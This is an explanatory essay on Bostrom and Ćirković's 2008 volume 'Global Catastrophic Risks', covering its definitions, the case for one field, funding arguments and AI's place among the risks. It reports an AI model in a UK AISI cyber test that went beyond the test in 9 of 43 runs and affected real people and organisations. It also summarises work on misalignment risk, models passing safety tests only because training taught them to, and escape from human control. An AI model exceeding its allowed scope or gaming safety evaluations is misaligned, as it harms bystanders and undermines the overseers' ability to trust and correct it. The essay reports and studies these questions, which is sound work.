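# Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 case for studying global catastrophic risks as one field

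## What was the 2008 book, and what did it count as a global catastrophic risk?

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) is a collection of essays on dangers that could do serious harm worldwide, including asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, edited it for Oxford University Press. The 26 contributors, counting the editors and the foreword's author, included a geologist, an influenza researcher, a Nobel laureate in physics and a federal judge. The editors argued in a 29-page introduction that the contributors were all working on parts of "a single field".

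### Origins and contents

The idea for the book dates from 2004, when Ćirković spent time in Oxford through a hospitality scheme run by its colleges. He worked at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, taught cosmology at the University of Novi Sad, and had a research interest in catastrophes in the history of life. Bostrom had a background in physics, computational neuroscience and philosophy, and from 2005 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a new research centre at Oxford. The book came out on 3 July 2008, two weeks before the institute held a conference with the same title as the book.

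Much of the vocabulary came from Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002). In it he introduced the term "existential risk" for threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential, and ranked the ways humanity might die out suddenly by how probable he thought them. He also complained that surprisingly little systematic work had been done on the subject. The philosopher John Leslie had published *The End of the World* in 1996, and Bostrom and Ćirković thank him for first interesting them in extreme risk. The astronomer Martin Rees followed with *Our Final Century* in 2003, and the American judge Richard Posner with *Catastrophe* in 2004. Each of these authors surveyed many dangers alone and had to write about much outside his own expertise, whereas Bostrom and Ćirković gave each danger to someone who already worked on it.

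Rees and Posner both wrote for the new volume. In his foreword, Rees warns that twenty-first-century technology will let individuals and small groups cause global damage. He argues that if we multiply probability by consequences, as insurance buyers do, some of the book's scenarios deserve more attention.

The 22 chapters are divided into an introduction and four parts. Part I (chapters 2 to 9) gives background on the distant future of the Earth and the universe, human evolution, the history of apocalyptic belief, the biases that distort judgement about disasters, and how engineers, insurers and governments handle risk. Part II (chapters 10 to 12) covers risks from nature: super-eruptions, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space. Part III (chapters 13 to 17) covers risks from unintended consequences: climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence, particle-accelerator experiments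 and social collapse. Part IV (chapters 18 to 22) covers risks from hostile acts: nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarian government.

The editors concede on page 7 that sorting risks into natural, unintended and hostile is often "fairly arbitrary", and they give examples with mixed causes. Plate tectonics cause earthquakes, but people decide where to build and with what, and an earthquake would do little harm if everyone lived in tents. Wind and rain affect how many people a nuclear bomb kills. Famine once followed mostly from drought or a shortage of prey, but now tends to follow from market failure, war or social breakdown. The editors put pandemics under unintended consequences, although most pathogens arise in nature, because human travel and trade strongly influence how germs evolve and spread.

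### The definition

Bostrom and Ćirković write in their opening sentence that the term "global catastrophic risk" "lacks a sharp definition". They use it loosely, for a risk that might be able "to inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". In their view, a catastrophe that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. They deliberately leave the range between these examples vague, because a precise cut-off "does not appear needful at this stage".

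A disaster could count for either its deaths or its economic damage, so one that killed few people could still qualify if the damage was large enough. In both examples, the ratio is a million dollars to one death. The editors don't mention this ratio, and it is probably just a result of using round numbers.

The editors also use "global" loosely, and seem to care more about a catastrophe's size than its geographic reach. Their list of past catastrophes that killed more than 10 million people includes the Spanish flu and the two world wars, but also the Taiping Rebellion of 1851 to 1864 and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, both of which happened within China.

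Later writers often treat the upper example as a threshold. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) present 10 million deaths or $10 trillion as the book's definition of a global catastrophe, which they call the most widely used in the field. The editors said only that a disaster of that size would count. They did not rule out one with 5 million deaths, and the Future of Humanity Institute repeated on its *Global Catastrophic Risks* web page in 2008 that no exact line between the two examples was necessary. The misreading is understandable because the editors used 10 million deaths as the cutoff for their historical list.

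Many existing causes of death would meet a threshold near that level. By the editors' figures, infectious disease kills about 15 million people a year, cardiovascular disease 18 million and cancer 8 million, and each could be called a global catastrophe already in progress. Ageing accounts for perhaps two-thirds of the 57 million deaths in a year, and they write that it would top the list of risks if it were merely probable rather than certain. They do not really resolve this difficulty. They say it would be "perverse" if research on possible catastrophes drew attention away from actual ones, but they mostly limit the book to things that might happen.

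### Scope, intensity and probability

The editors describe the severity of a risk by its scope (how many people, or other beings that matter morally, it would affect), its intensity (how badly it would affect them) and its probability (how likely it is, on the best judgement that present evidence allows). A diagram on page 3 plots scope against intensity. Scope ranges from personal through local and global to trans-generational, which includes everyone who could exist in the future. Intensity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to terminal, which covers death and any permanent and drastic loss of quality of life.

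Global catastrophic risks fill the four boxes of the grid where scope is global or trans-generational and intensity is endurable or terminal. The Spanish flu of 1918 and 1919 was global but endurable, because humanity recovered even though the flu killed at least 20 to 50 million people, by the editors' figures. An existential risk is trans-generational and terminal, which puts it in the top right corner. A fatal car crash is terminal but personal in scope, so it sits at the bottom right, outside the four boxes.

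A risk's place on the diagram depends on how bad the event would be, not how likely it is. A nearly impossible accident that destroyed the planet would therefore appear in the same corner as a far more likely cause of extinction. Showing probability would require a third axis.

Bostrom's 2002 version of the diagram had only six boxes, and any risk that was both global and terminal counted as existential. The 2008 version adds a row for future generations, so a risk can be global and terminal without being existential. The editors put ageing in this category, with a question mark. Ageing kills most of the people alive at any time, but new generations replace them.

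In the 2008 book, Bostrom and Ćirković count a risk as existential if it could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or could leave that life permanently much worse off than it might have been. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe. The editors name totalitarianism as a potentially existential risk because a worldwide tyranny with no rivals might last indefinitely.

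Bostrom and Ćirković give several reasons for treating existential risks with special care. Nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so societies cannot learn to manage the risk by trial and error, as they have with fires and floods. The historical record is also a poor guide, because any species that looks back will find that it has survived so far, whether such disasters are common or rare. How much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe with survivors depends on how much moral weight one gives to people who might exist later, and the editors leave that question open. They still chose the wider category of global catastrophic risks for the book because they wanted a "broader foundation of systematic thinking about big risks in general".

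### Cut-offs at 10% and 25%

Bostrom and Ćirković left the exact threshold open, and other researchers have since proposed numbers. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, chose the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. Their definition, as Gizmodo quoted it, covers events or processes that would kill roughly that share "or have a comparable impact", so disasters that do their damage by other means can also qualify. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, chose 25% and also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. They call a 10% loss with the same disruption a "global decimation risk". They use 10% to mark a loss that has precedents and 25% to mark one that has none, and they describe both figures as partly arbitrary.

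World population was about 6.8 billion in 2008 and is about 8.3 billion in 2026, which gives the following numbers of deaths.

| Cut-off | Deaths needed in 2008 | Deaths needed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper example of Bostrom and Ćirković, read as a threshold | 10 million (0.15% of humanity) | 10 million (0.12%) |
| 10%, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | 680 million | 830 million |
| 25%, Kemp and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 2.1 billion |

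The percentage rules are stricter by a factor of about 70 to 200, and whether Covid-19 was a global catastrophe depends on which rule is used. Sundaram and Mani give a toll of 7 million deaths, with upper estimates of 20 million. Seven million falls in the range that the 2008 editors left open, and 20 million is well above their upper example. At either toll, the pandemic could also qualify through its economic cost. It would have had to kill about 780 million people, 39 times the upper estimate, to reach 10% of the 2020 population, and nearly 2 billion to reach 25%.

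The Spanish flu also falls short of the 10% threshold, even though the editors use it as an example of a global catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani calculate that even the highest estimate, 100 million deaths, was 5.4% of the people then alive. (Gizmodo's article on the 2016 report gives 10%, but HuffPost's gives at most 5%.) The Black Death killed about one in six of the world's people, according to HuffPost, which is above 10% but below 25%. Sundaram and Mani cite estimates above half, but that looks more like a figure for Europe than for the world.

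Only a handful of events in recorded history meet a 10% threshold, and perhaps none meet a 25% threshold. That suits Kemp and colleagues, who wanted a category for unprecedented events. But it leaves researchers almost no past cases to study, whereas the looser 2008 usage includes world wars, famines and several pandemics.

### Why speculative risks count

Bostrom and Ćirković also include subjective risks, meaning dangers that may not exist but that nobody can yet rule out. Their example is an empty cave. If you don't know whether a lion lives in it, the cave is unsafe as far as you can tell, and it makes sense to stay out if the expected harm of going in is greater than the expected benefit. Similarly, there may be no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the next century, but people have to treat a collision as possible until astronomers have mapped the orbits.

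In 2002, Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk, because there was some concern beforehand that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom argued that people have to act on the knowledge they have at the time. The 2008 book has a chapter on particle accelerators for much the same reason. The editors think the objective danger from these experiments is probably zero, but they are not certain. They add that it is useful to learn that a risk is small, and that the method used to show this may work for other risks.

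Some risks are also harder to estimate than others. Astronomers can count craters and track nearby asteroids, and if the record showed one impact every thousand years, with no trend, then 0.1% would be a sound estimate for next year. There is no such record for a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, or for the rise of a world dictatorship before 2100, so estimates of those risks rely on analogy, plausibility and judgement. The editors prefer rigorous methods where they exist, but on page 6 they call it "misplaced scientism" to study only the risks that allow them, because researchers would then ignore many of the largest risks. They also reject a split between scientific and speculative risks, and see a continuum from the easily analysed to the barely tractable. In a footnote, they add that the drunk who looks for his keys where the light is best is not necessarily irrational, because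 the chance of finding an answer is a fair reason to choose a question.

This seems right as a reason not to ignore a danger merely because it is hard to measure, but it helps less in deciding which dangers are too speculative to include. In his 2002 ranking of sudden extinctions, Bostrom put the possibility that we live in a computer simulation, and that someone shuts it down, in third place, ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered virus. The visitor in the cave example uses a test, weighing expected harm against expected benefit, but that test needs a probability, which nobody can measure for the speculative risks.

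Experts' estimates can differ widely even for an old natural hazard. Sundaram and Mani contrast two estimates of volcanic risk this century: 1 in 10,000, from the philosopher Toby Ord, and 1 in 6, from Mani and the volcanologist Michael Cassidy. The figures differ partly because Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, while Cassidy and Mani were estimating the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation.

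The editors admit that their selection of topics favours smaller risks that scientists had already studied, and they warn readers not to judge a danger's seriousness by the number of pages it gets. Large-scale conventional war has no chapter, though they say it deserved one.

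## Why study such different dangers together, and does AI belong among them?

Bostrom and Ćirković raise the most obvious objection to their book on its first page. Volcanoes, tyrannies and physics experiments seem to have so little in common that a book about all of them might be as unfocused as one on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". They first reply, modestly, that they are confident their subject is "at least somewhat more useful and coherent" than that.

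Bostrom and Ćirković then give four arguments for studying the dangers together. First, some do their damage in the same way. Second, the dangers raise many of the same problems of method. Third, people have limited attention and have to choose between them. Fourth, a precaution against one danger can make another worse. AI is a hard case because they think it may be the greatest long-term challenge, yet the first argument mostly doesn't apply to it.

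### Shared causes of damage

A large asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw huge amounts of soot and fine particles into the atmosphere, which would block sunlight, cool the planet and ruin harvests. The geologist Michael Rampino describes a past case in chapter 10. When Toba, a volcano in Indonesia, erupted about 75,000 years ago, land temperatures fell by 5 to 15°C, and by some estimates only about 4,000 people survived. Sundaram and Mani say this population crash is much contested, but the case for studying these dangers together depends only on the cooling.

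Dangers that do damage in the same way can also share a remedy. The world held about two months' supply of grain in 2008, and the editors point out that a larger stockpile would help in any catastrophe that cut food production for a while. Someone who compared the stockpile's cost only with its benefit after a volcanic eruption would undervalue it.

Many disasters could also do much of their damage through social collapse. In chapter 17, the economist Robin Hanson compares this to slipping on a flight of stairs, where the main danger is that one slip leads to another and then to a long fall. A judge whose life is in danger may start to take bribes. Thieves then expect to get away with theft, and other people stop investing in anything thieves might take and may also lose trust in banks and paper money. As a result, production can fall much further than the original damage would explain.

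Hanson also argues that for some kinds of disaster, rare, very large events do most of the harm. The sizes of many disasters seem to follow a power law, in which the chance of an event larger than *S* is proportional to *S* to the power −α. If α is 2, a disaster ten times as large is 100 times as rare, so small events do most of the damage. If α is 0.5, a disaster ten times as large is only about three times as rare, so the largest events do most of it. α is high for car accidents but seems to be low for wars and plagues.

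He proposes permanently inhabited refuges, perhaps in a deep mineshaft, from which a small group could repopulate the Earth. Like the grain, a refuge would be useful after several kinds of catastrophe.

### Shared problems of method

The same mistakes distort people's judgement of many different risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, surveys them in chapter 5. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, although adding details cannot make a story more probable. Another problem is a selection effect, which matters most for extinction. People can only observe a past in which humanity survived, so that survival is a poor guide to future risk.

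Researchers in every area also have to allow for errors in their own models. Suppose physicists calculate that an accelerator experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth, but their calculation has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. If the chance of destruction given such a mistake is one in 10,000, the overall risk is about one in 10 million. That is a hundred times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. The editors add that the physicists best able to judge such an experiment also have a stake in it going ahead.

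This is a good reason for risk researchers to learn from one another, but it doesn't define a field very well, because doctors and investors commit the conjunction fallacy too.

### Scarce attention and harmful precautions

The editors argue that people who consider risks one at a time may become fixated on whichever danger has caught the public's imagination. They thought global warming was getting a disproportionate share of the attention paid to global risks. They also note that in most people's minds the First World War, which killed about 19 million people, almost completely overshadows the Spanish flu, which killed more.

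This argument would work even if the dangers had nothing in common, just as a family has to choose between a new roof and a dentist's bill though the two are unrelated. But it is also an argument for studying malaria and poverty alongside these dangers, since they compete for the same money and attention. The editors partly accept this, and ask readers to consider catastrophic risks within a wider set of challenges.

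The last argument is that precautions can create new hazards. The economist Bryan Caplan worries in chapter 22 that a world government, even one that began as a democracy, could turn into a permanent tyranny. This matters to anyone who favours stronger global institutions to control dangerous technology. Such side effects should be weighed, but they need not be decisive. Caplan notes, for example, that longer lives would make stable dictatorships slightly more likely, but he thinks it would be madness to make everyone die of old age for that reason.

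*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas 2024, first published in 2018) gives an example of one precaution that affects three risks. Governments could use AI surveillance to catch someone engineering a pandemic, but a totalitarian regime could use the same tools to find its opponents. The tools might also reveal the positions of hidden nuclear weapons, which would weaken deterrence because each side relies on some of its weapons surviving an attack. A specialist in pandemics could easily miss the other two effects.

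### What the book says about AI

In their introduction, the editors say that AI is not an ongoing or imminent catastrophic risk, and that it is less widely accepted as a cause for concern than pandemics are. They put the present risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the human brain, at virtually zero because it did not exist. But they call general AI beyond the human level one of the main challenges for humanity's long-term future, and arguably the main one, and say that a friendly superintelligence could remove many of the other risks.

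Yudkowsky makes the detailed case in chapter 15. He warns readers against imagining an AI as a kind of person, and defines intelligence in terms of an "optimization process", a system that can reach very specific outcomes among a vast number of possibilities. Under this definition, the outcomes need not be good for people. He thinks builders could go wrong in two ways.

Philosophical failure means building the wrong thing. Yudkowsky imagines a sincere communist who programs an AI to bring about communism. The program might work as intended and still make people miserable. The programmer made the political system the AI's goal, when it was meant as a means of making people better off, so the AI would have no reason to change course if the system failed.

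Technical failure means the code does not do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed their tests but did no better than chance at the Pentagon. All the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

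Yudkowsky applies the lesson to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices and then pursue it. Yudkowsky objects that a superintelligence with this goal might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. The design would seem to work while the machine was weak, because it could then produce smiles only by helping people. Hibbard replied that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general, and that in his design people's expressions of agreement would shape the machine's idea of happiness. Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagree largely about whether people could still correct a machine once it was cleverer than they were, which Yudkowsky doubts.

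He also expects that AI could improve very suddenly, because an AI that can improve its own design may become better at making further improvements. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If each improvement to an AI led to an average of 0.9994 more, one improvement would start a chain of about 1,700 before progress stopped. At 1.0006, the expected number would grow without limit. The analogy shows how a tiny difference could matter, but it gives no reason to think the real number is above one.

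### Which of the arguments cover AI?

Bostrom and Ćirković say that Hanson's argument about social collapse does not apply to superintelligence as Yudkowsky describes it. In that case, they write, people may be "either completely safe or altogether doomed", with little chance of anything in between. The argument about soot and lost harvests doesn't apply either. Sheltering in a mineshaft would also do little to protect people from a machine that could, in Yudkowsky's scenario, rearrange all the matter in the solar system.

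The other three arguments do cover AI. Yudkowsky considers it the hardest risk in the book to discuss, because there are no accident statistics and no well-tested model, and he urges readers to study his chapter on biases first. Anyone comparing the largest risks has to include AI, because leaving it out means treating the risk as zero. AI may also be the clearest case of a technology that could reduce some risks while creating others. So the case for including AI in 2008 depended more on how people should reason about risks and choose among them than on any physical resemblance between AI and the other dangers.

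### AI in late 2026

The judgement that AI was not an imminent risk is now out of date, at least as a reason to wait. Developers assess catastrophic risk from models they have already built, and outside reviewers check some of these assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the AI company Anthropic's assessment of the danger from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers, from the evaluation group METR, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

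Such assessments can quickly become outdated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. These findings bear on Yudkowsky's chain of improvements because AI that does AI research could help build its successors.

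The study of AI risk clearly has the problems of method that the editors described. AI companies have a stake in the answer, as the physicists did with their accelerator. Anthropic had the right to veto the misalignment review, although Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that their conclusions stayed the same. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI-risk writer Ajeya Cotra (2026) adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests. She also reports that some researchers and industry leaders now consider the danger urgent enough to slow AI development soon.

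AI has also become more closely connected to other dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons alongside misalignment, and the company has a separate risk threshold for the development of new such weapons. The editors warned in 2008 that the technical barriers to making dangerous germs were falling. An AI that supplied missing expertise would lower them further, so researchers need to know about both biology and AI to assess that risk properly.

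The evidence on cyberattacks is direct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

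These incidents matter to the editors' argument partly because they fell far short of catastrophe. AI can evidently do harm short of doom, and a much larger attack on banks or power grids could start the sort of collapse Hanson describes. His argument therefore covers some dangers from present-day AI, though still not superintelligence.

The nuclear link rests more on reasoning than on events. Liu and colleagues make a plausible point about hidden weapons, but they are warning about what better surveillance might do. The new links make a strong case for AI researchers to work with specialists in biology and computer security, but they do much less to connect AI with asteroids.

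### The objection that hazards are only part of the risk

Some researchers accept that the dangers belong together but think that a list of hazards is the wrong way to organise them. Liu and colleagues argue that civilisations have often declined slowly, through several interacting weaknesses, without any spectacular blow. They propose this formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

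In their earthquake example, the earthquake is the hazard, weak buildings and institutions are the vulnerability, and their location in an earthquake zone is the exposure. Nobody could put real numbers into the formula for most existential risks. The formula is useful mainly because it implies that people can lower a risk by reducing any of the three factors.

They also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some exist simply because people need food and air. Others come from omission, such as the lack of an asteroid defence, or from negligence, such as growing the same few staple crops worldwide. Governments create some on purpose, for example by keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false. Law can do far more about missiles than about the need for air. The authors fear that a technical fix for one hazard may give politicians an excuse to ignore the underlying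 weaknesses.

Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed another scheme in 2018, which Sundaram and Mani summarise. It classifies a catastrophe by the critical system that fails, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. In a major asteroid impact, people lack the technology to stop the asteroid, a dust cloud spreads the damage, and the food system fails because crops lose sunlight. A super-eruption differs at the start, since nobody can prevent one, but the cloud and the failure of the food system are much the same. The scheme therefore shows why food reserves would help against both, which is often harder to see when asteroids and volcanoes are listed separately.

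Focusing on vulnerability can also reveal dangers that a list of the largest hazards would miss. Sundaram and Mani describe 2021 research, in which Mani took part, on volcanoes near important shipping lanes and undersea cables. An eruption there could cause worldwide disruption even if it were much smaller than a super-eruption.

Arnscheidt and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that much of the risk emerges from the global system itself. Besides hazards and vulnerabilities, they include amplification, which makes the damage grow, and latent risk, which becomes active only when the system changes. A project to cool the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere may be an example of latent risk. Liu and colleagues warn that it could backfire badly if interrupted, and another catastrophe might interrupt it.

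These approaches also have limits. Liu and colleagues concede that vulnerability hardly matters for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. Yudkowsky's superintelligence probably belongs in the same group, because it would threaten every critical system at once. A search for vulnerabilities can also become very broad. Liu and colleagues' examples include greeting customs, birth rates and dependence on markets, and they draw on the history of fallen civilisations. A field that covers all this as well as crop monocultures comes close to being a collection of unrelated subjects.

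The introduction contains more of this thinking than the chapter list suggests. The editors say that earthquake risk depends on both nature and what people build, and that social collapse makes other disasters worse. They discuss how germs spread more easily as ways of life become more uniform, and how a totalitarian government can miss dangers because people are afraid to report bad news. In their conclusion, they ask for more research on systemic risks and name totalitarianism as only one example.

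The objection is therefore stronger against how the book divides its subject than against the editors' views. Still, they gave social collapse one chapter of its own and offered no general method for finding the weaknesses that several hazards share. Avin's three factors are a start on such a method, and they support the editors' claim that different disasters can cause harm in the same way.

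## Did the introduction ask for funding in proportion to the stakes?

Bostrom and Ćirković do not ask for funding to match the harm each danger could do, though they compare risks by size and complain that some get too much attention. On page 28 they write that a larger risk may not deserve more resources than a smaller one, because people can't reduce it or because the only remedies are too expensive or too dangerous. A small risk may deserve priority if it is cheap and easy to fix. Their example is the thinning of the ozone layer, a problem they thought was well on its way to a solution.

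Bostrom and Ćirković's rule of thumb is to give most attention to the risks that are largest, most urgent or both. They write that a wise person does not install a burglar alarm "when the house is on fire". So a risk's size is a first guide to where to look, but it doesn't determine how much to spend.

The editors also distinguish a catastrophe's scale from its expected harm, which is the harm it would do multiplied by its probability. Global catastrophes are by definition the largest in scope, but hunger, disease and small-scale violence have killed many more people over history. Partly for this reason, the editors warn against neglecting infectious disease and ageing. They suggest that partial progress against ageing, through healthier habits or research into its biology, might save many more lives in expectation than eliminating some of the risks in the book.

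### Two invented risks

Suppose one risk causes expected losses of $10 billion a year, another causes $1 billion, and a government has $10 million to spend. Spending it all on the larger risk would cut that risk by 0.05% and prevent $5 million of expected losses. Spending it all on the smaller risk would cut that risk by 5% and prevent $50 million. A split in proportion to the size of the risks would put about $9.1 million into the larger one. If each dollar spent on a given risk prevented the same amount of loss, the split would prevent only about $9 million of expected losses in total, which is less than it cost.

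The government should compare risks by marginal return, the reduction in expected harm that the next dollar buys. This return usually falls as the cheapest measures are used up, so the government should fund the smaller risk only until a dollar would do more good elsewhere. Proportional funding would be the best policy in the special case where each doubling of spending on any danger removed the same share of its original expected loss. Asteroids, pandemics and dictatorships are unlikely to all fit that pattern.

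### Posner's implied probability

Marginal returns are hard to estimate, and in chapter 9 Richard Posner offers a rougher check. He divides a government's yearly spending against a disaster by the damage the disaster would do. The result, which he calls the implied probability, is the yearly chance of the disaster if the spending equals the expected loss (probability multiplied by damage). In the introduction's example, a government spends $1 million a year against a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage, which implies a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year. If experts think the real chance is much higher, the government may be spending too little.

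NASA was spending about $4 million a year on finding dangerous asteroids. That equals the expected yearly loss from a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage, the editors' example of a global loss, if its yearly chance were 1 in 2.5 million. In chapter 11, the astronomer William Napier expects an asteroid more than a kilometre across to hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is five times as often. The size of the gap depends heavily on which kind of impact is considered.

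| Impact | Estimated chance per year | Assumed loss | Implied probability | Estimate divided by implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 metres across | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | 1 in 2.5 million | 25 to 250 |
| More than 1 kilometre | 1 in 500,000 | $10 trillion | 1 in 2.5 million | 5 |
| 10 kilometres | 1 in 75 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 2 |

The chances in the first two rows are Napier's, and the last row uses Posner's figures. The $10 trillion figure is surely too low for an asteroid of a kilometre or two, which Napier thinks could end civilisation. It may be too high for a 500-metre asteroid, since researchers disagree about whether an ocean impact of that size would send deadly waves to distant coasts.

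All three rows suggest underspending, but the editors warn in a footnote that the method is only a rough first attempt. If $1 million buys every possible precaution, nobody should spend more, however likely the disaster is. Posner makes the same point about bioterrorism. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year against attacks that might, at worst, do $1 quadrillion of damage. That spending would equal the expected loss if the yearly chance of such an attack were 1 in 500,000, which he thinks is too low. But if the $2 billion had already cut the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the remaining expected loss would be $100 billion a year, and there might still be nothing useful left to buy. Hiring more people to work on defence could even increase the risk, because more people would then know how to mount an attack.

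The value of more asteroid funding depended on what it was spent on. NASA's survey aimed to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide by the end of 2008, and the more it found, the less there was to gain from looking for the rest. Posner feared that the mapping might take another decade at the existing rate, so extra money could at least have bought earlier warning. Smaller asteroids were almost entirely unexplored. Napier also worried about very dark comets, but more money for the existing searches would have helped little, because those searches essentially couldn't detect such comets.

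Posner has a plausible explanation for why governments might spend too little. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has just under a 10% chance of happening within a decade, so most politicians will have left office before it happens. Small countries may also wait for large ones to pay.

### The weight of future people

The $600 trillion in the table is Posner's deliberately low figure for the cost of human extinction. Any such figure depends on how much we value people who might exist later, the question that Bostrom and Ćirković left open. They add in a footnote on page 4 that, under many theories that sum the good in everyone's lives, doing the most good means, in practice, minimising existential risk. They also note that such theories have trouble with infinity, because saving humanity does not increase the total if the universe already contains an infinite amount of good.

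Economists usually discount future costs by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, and Posner shows how much the result depends on the percentage chosen. A loss of $1 a year forever is worth $25 today at 4% and $100 at 1%. Discounting at 4% therefore gives the same total as counting the first 25 years of losses in full and ignoring the rest, while at 1% the equivalent period is 100 years.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom did not discount future lives. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, and each lived for about a century, the future would hold 10 quadrillion lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then be worth 100 million lives. He proposed a rule called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He called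 it a rule of thumb because there are other moral aims.

Bostrom is valuing reductions in risk, so this is still not an argument for funding in proportion to the stakes. But it would rank almost any achievable cut in extinction risk above work on malaria or ageing, which the 2008 introduction did not do.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full, but disputes the arithmetic. Humanity would have to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries, to reach Bostrom's total. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires an extinction risk of no more than about 2 in a million per century, but Bostrom says that estimates of 10 to 20% for this century are fairly typical. A tiny cut in the risk over the whole billion years can therefore require an enormous drop in the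 risk per century, and people today can probably do little about the risk in distant centuries.

He also objects that people who escape one danger may soon die from another. If people lower the risk only in their own century, and every later century has a risk *r*, then the gain in centuries of human life is the cut in risk divided by *r*. With a billion people and a risk of 20%, Bostrom's cut of 1 in 100 million would be worth about 50 lives rather than 100 million. At a risk of 1%, it would be worth about 1,000. Oddly, the more dangerous people think the future is, the less they should expect to gain by removing a single danger.

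Thorstad applies this to a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what a $250 billion biosecurity programme would achieve. On their most favourable model, the programme would save a year of life for $5 or less. If the background risk is 20% and the programme helps only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad reckons that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

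His last objection is that demographers project only 20 to 30 billion more births, ever, if women settle at an average of 1.66 children each. A war or famine with many survivors would then matter much more relative to extinction, which partly supports the editors' decision to study global catastrophic risks in general rather than extinction alone.

These corrections have weak points too. The 50-life figure depends on the risk staying at 20% forever. If humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and the risk later falls to almost nothing, surviving this century could secure a very long future, and something close to Bostrom's figure might be right. Projections of birth rates over many centuries are also unreliable. So the dispute is partly about how much future people matter morally and partly about a forecast that nobody can check.

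*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a different objection to maxipok, arguing that people can improve the long-run future in many ways besides preventing an existential catastrophe. Focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were sharply divided between very good and very bad ones, but perhaps they aren't.

### A case that ignores future generations

Governments may not need to settle any of this. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that Bostrom's kind of reasoning "overshoots". They say a government that fully accepted it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny cuts in risk, and voters would vote it out. They instead use the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

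In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Even discounted at a steep 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

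The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. By the same calculation, the package would not pay for itself if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley start from a risk of 1.85% per decade, so a 0.1-point reduction removes only about a twentieth of it. If the risk were ten times smaller, the same reduction would remove more than half of it, which is hard to believe.

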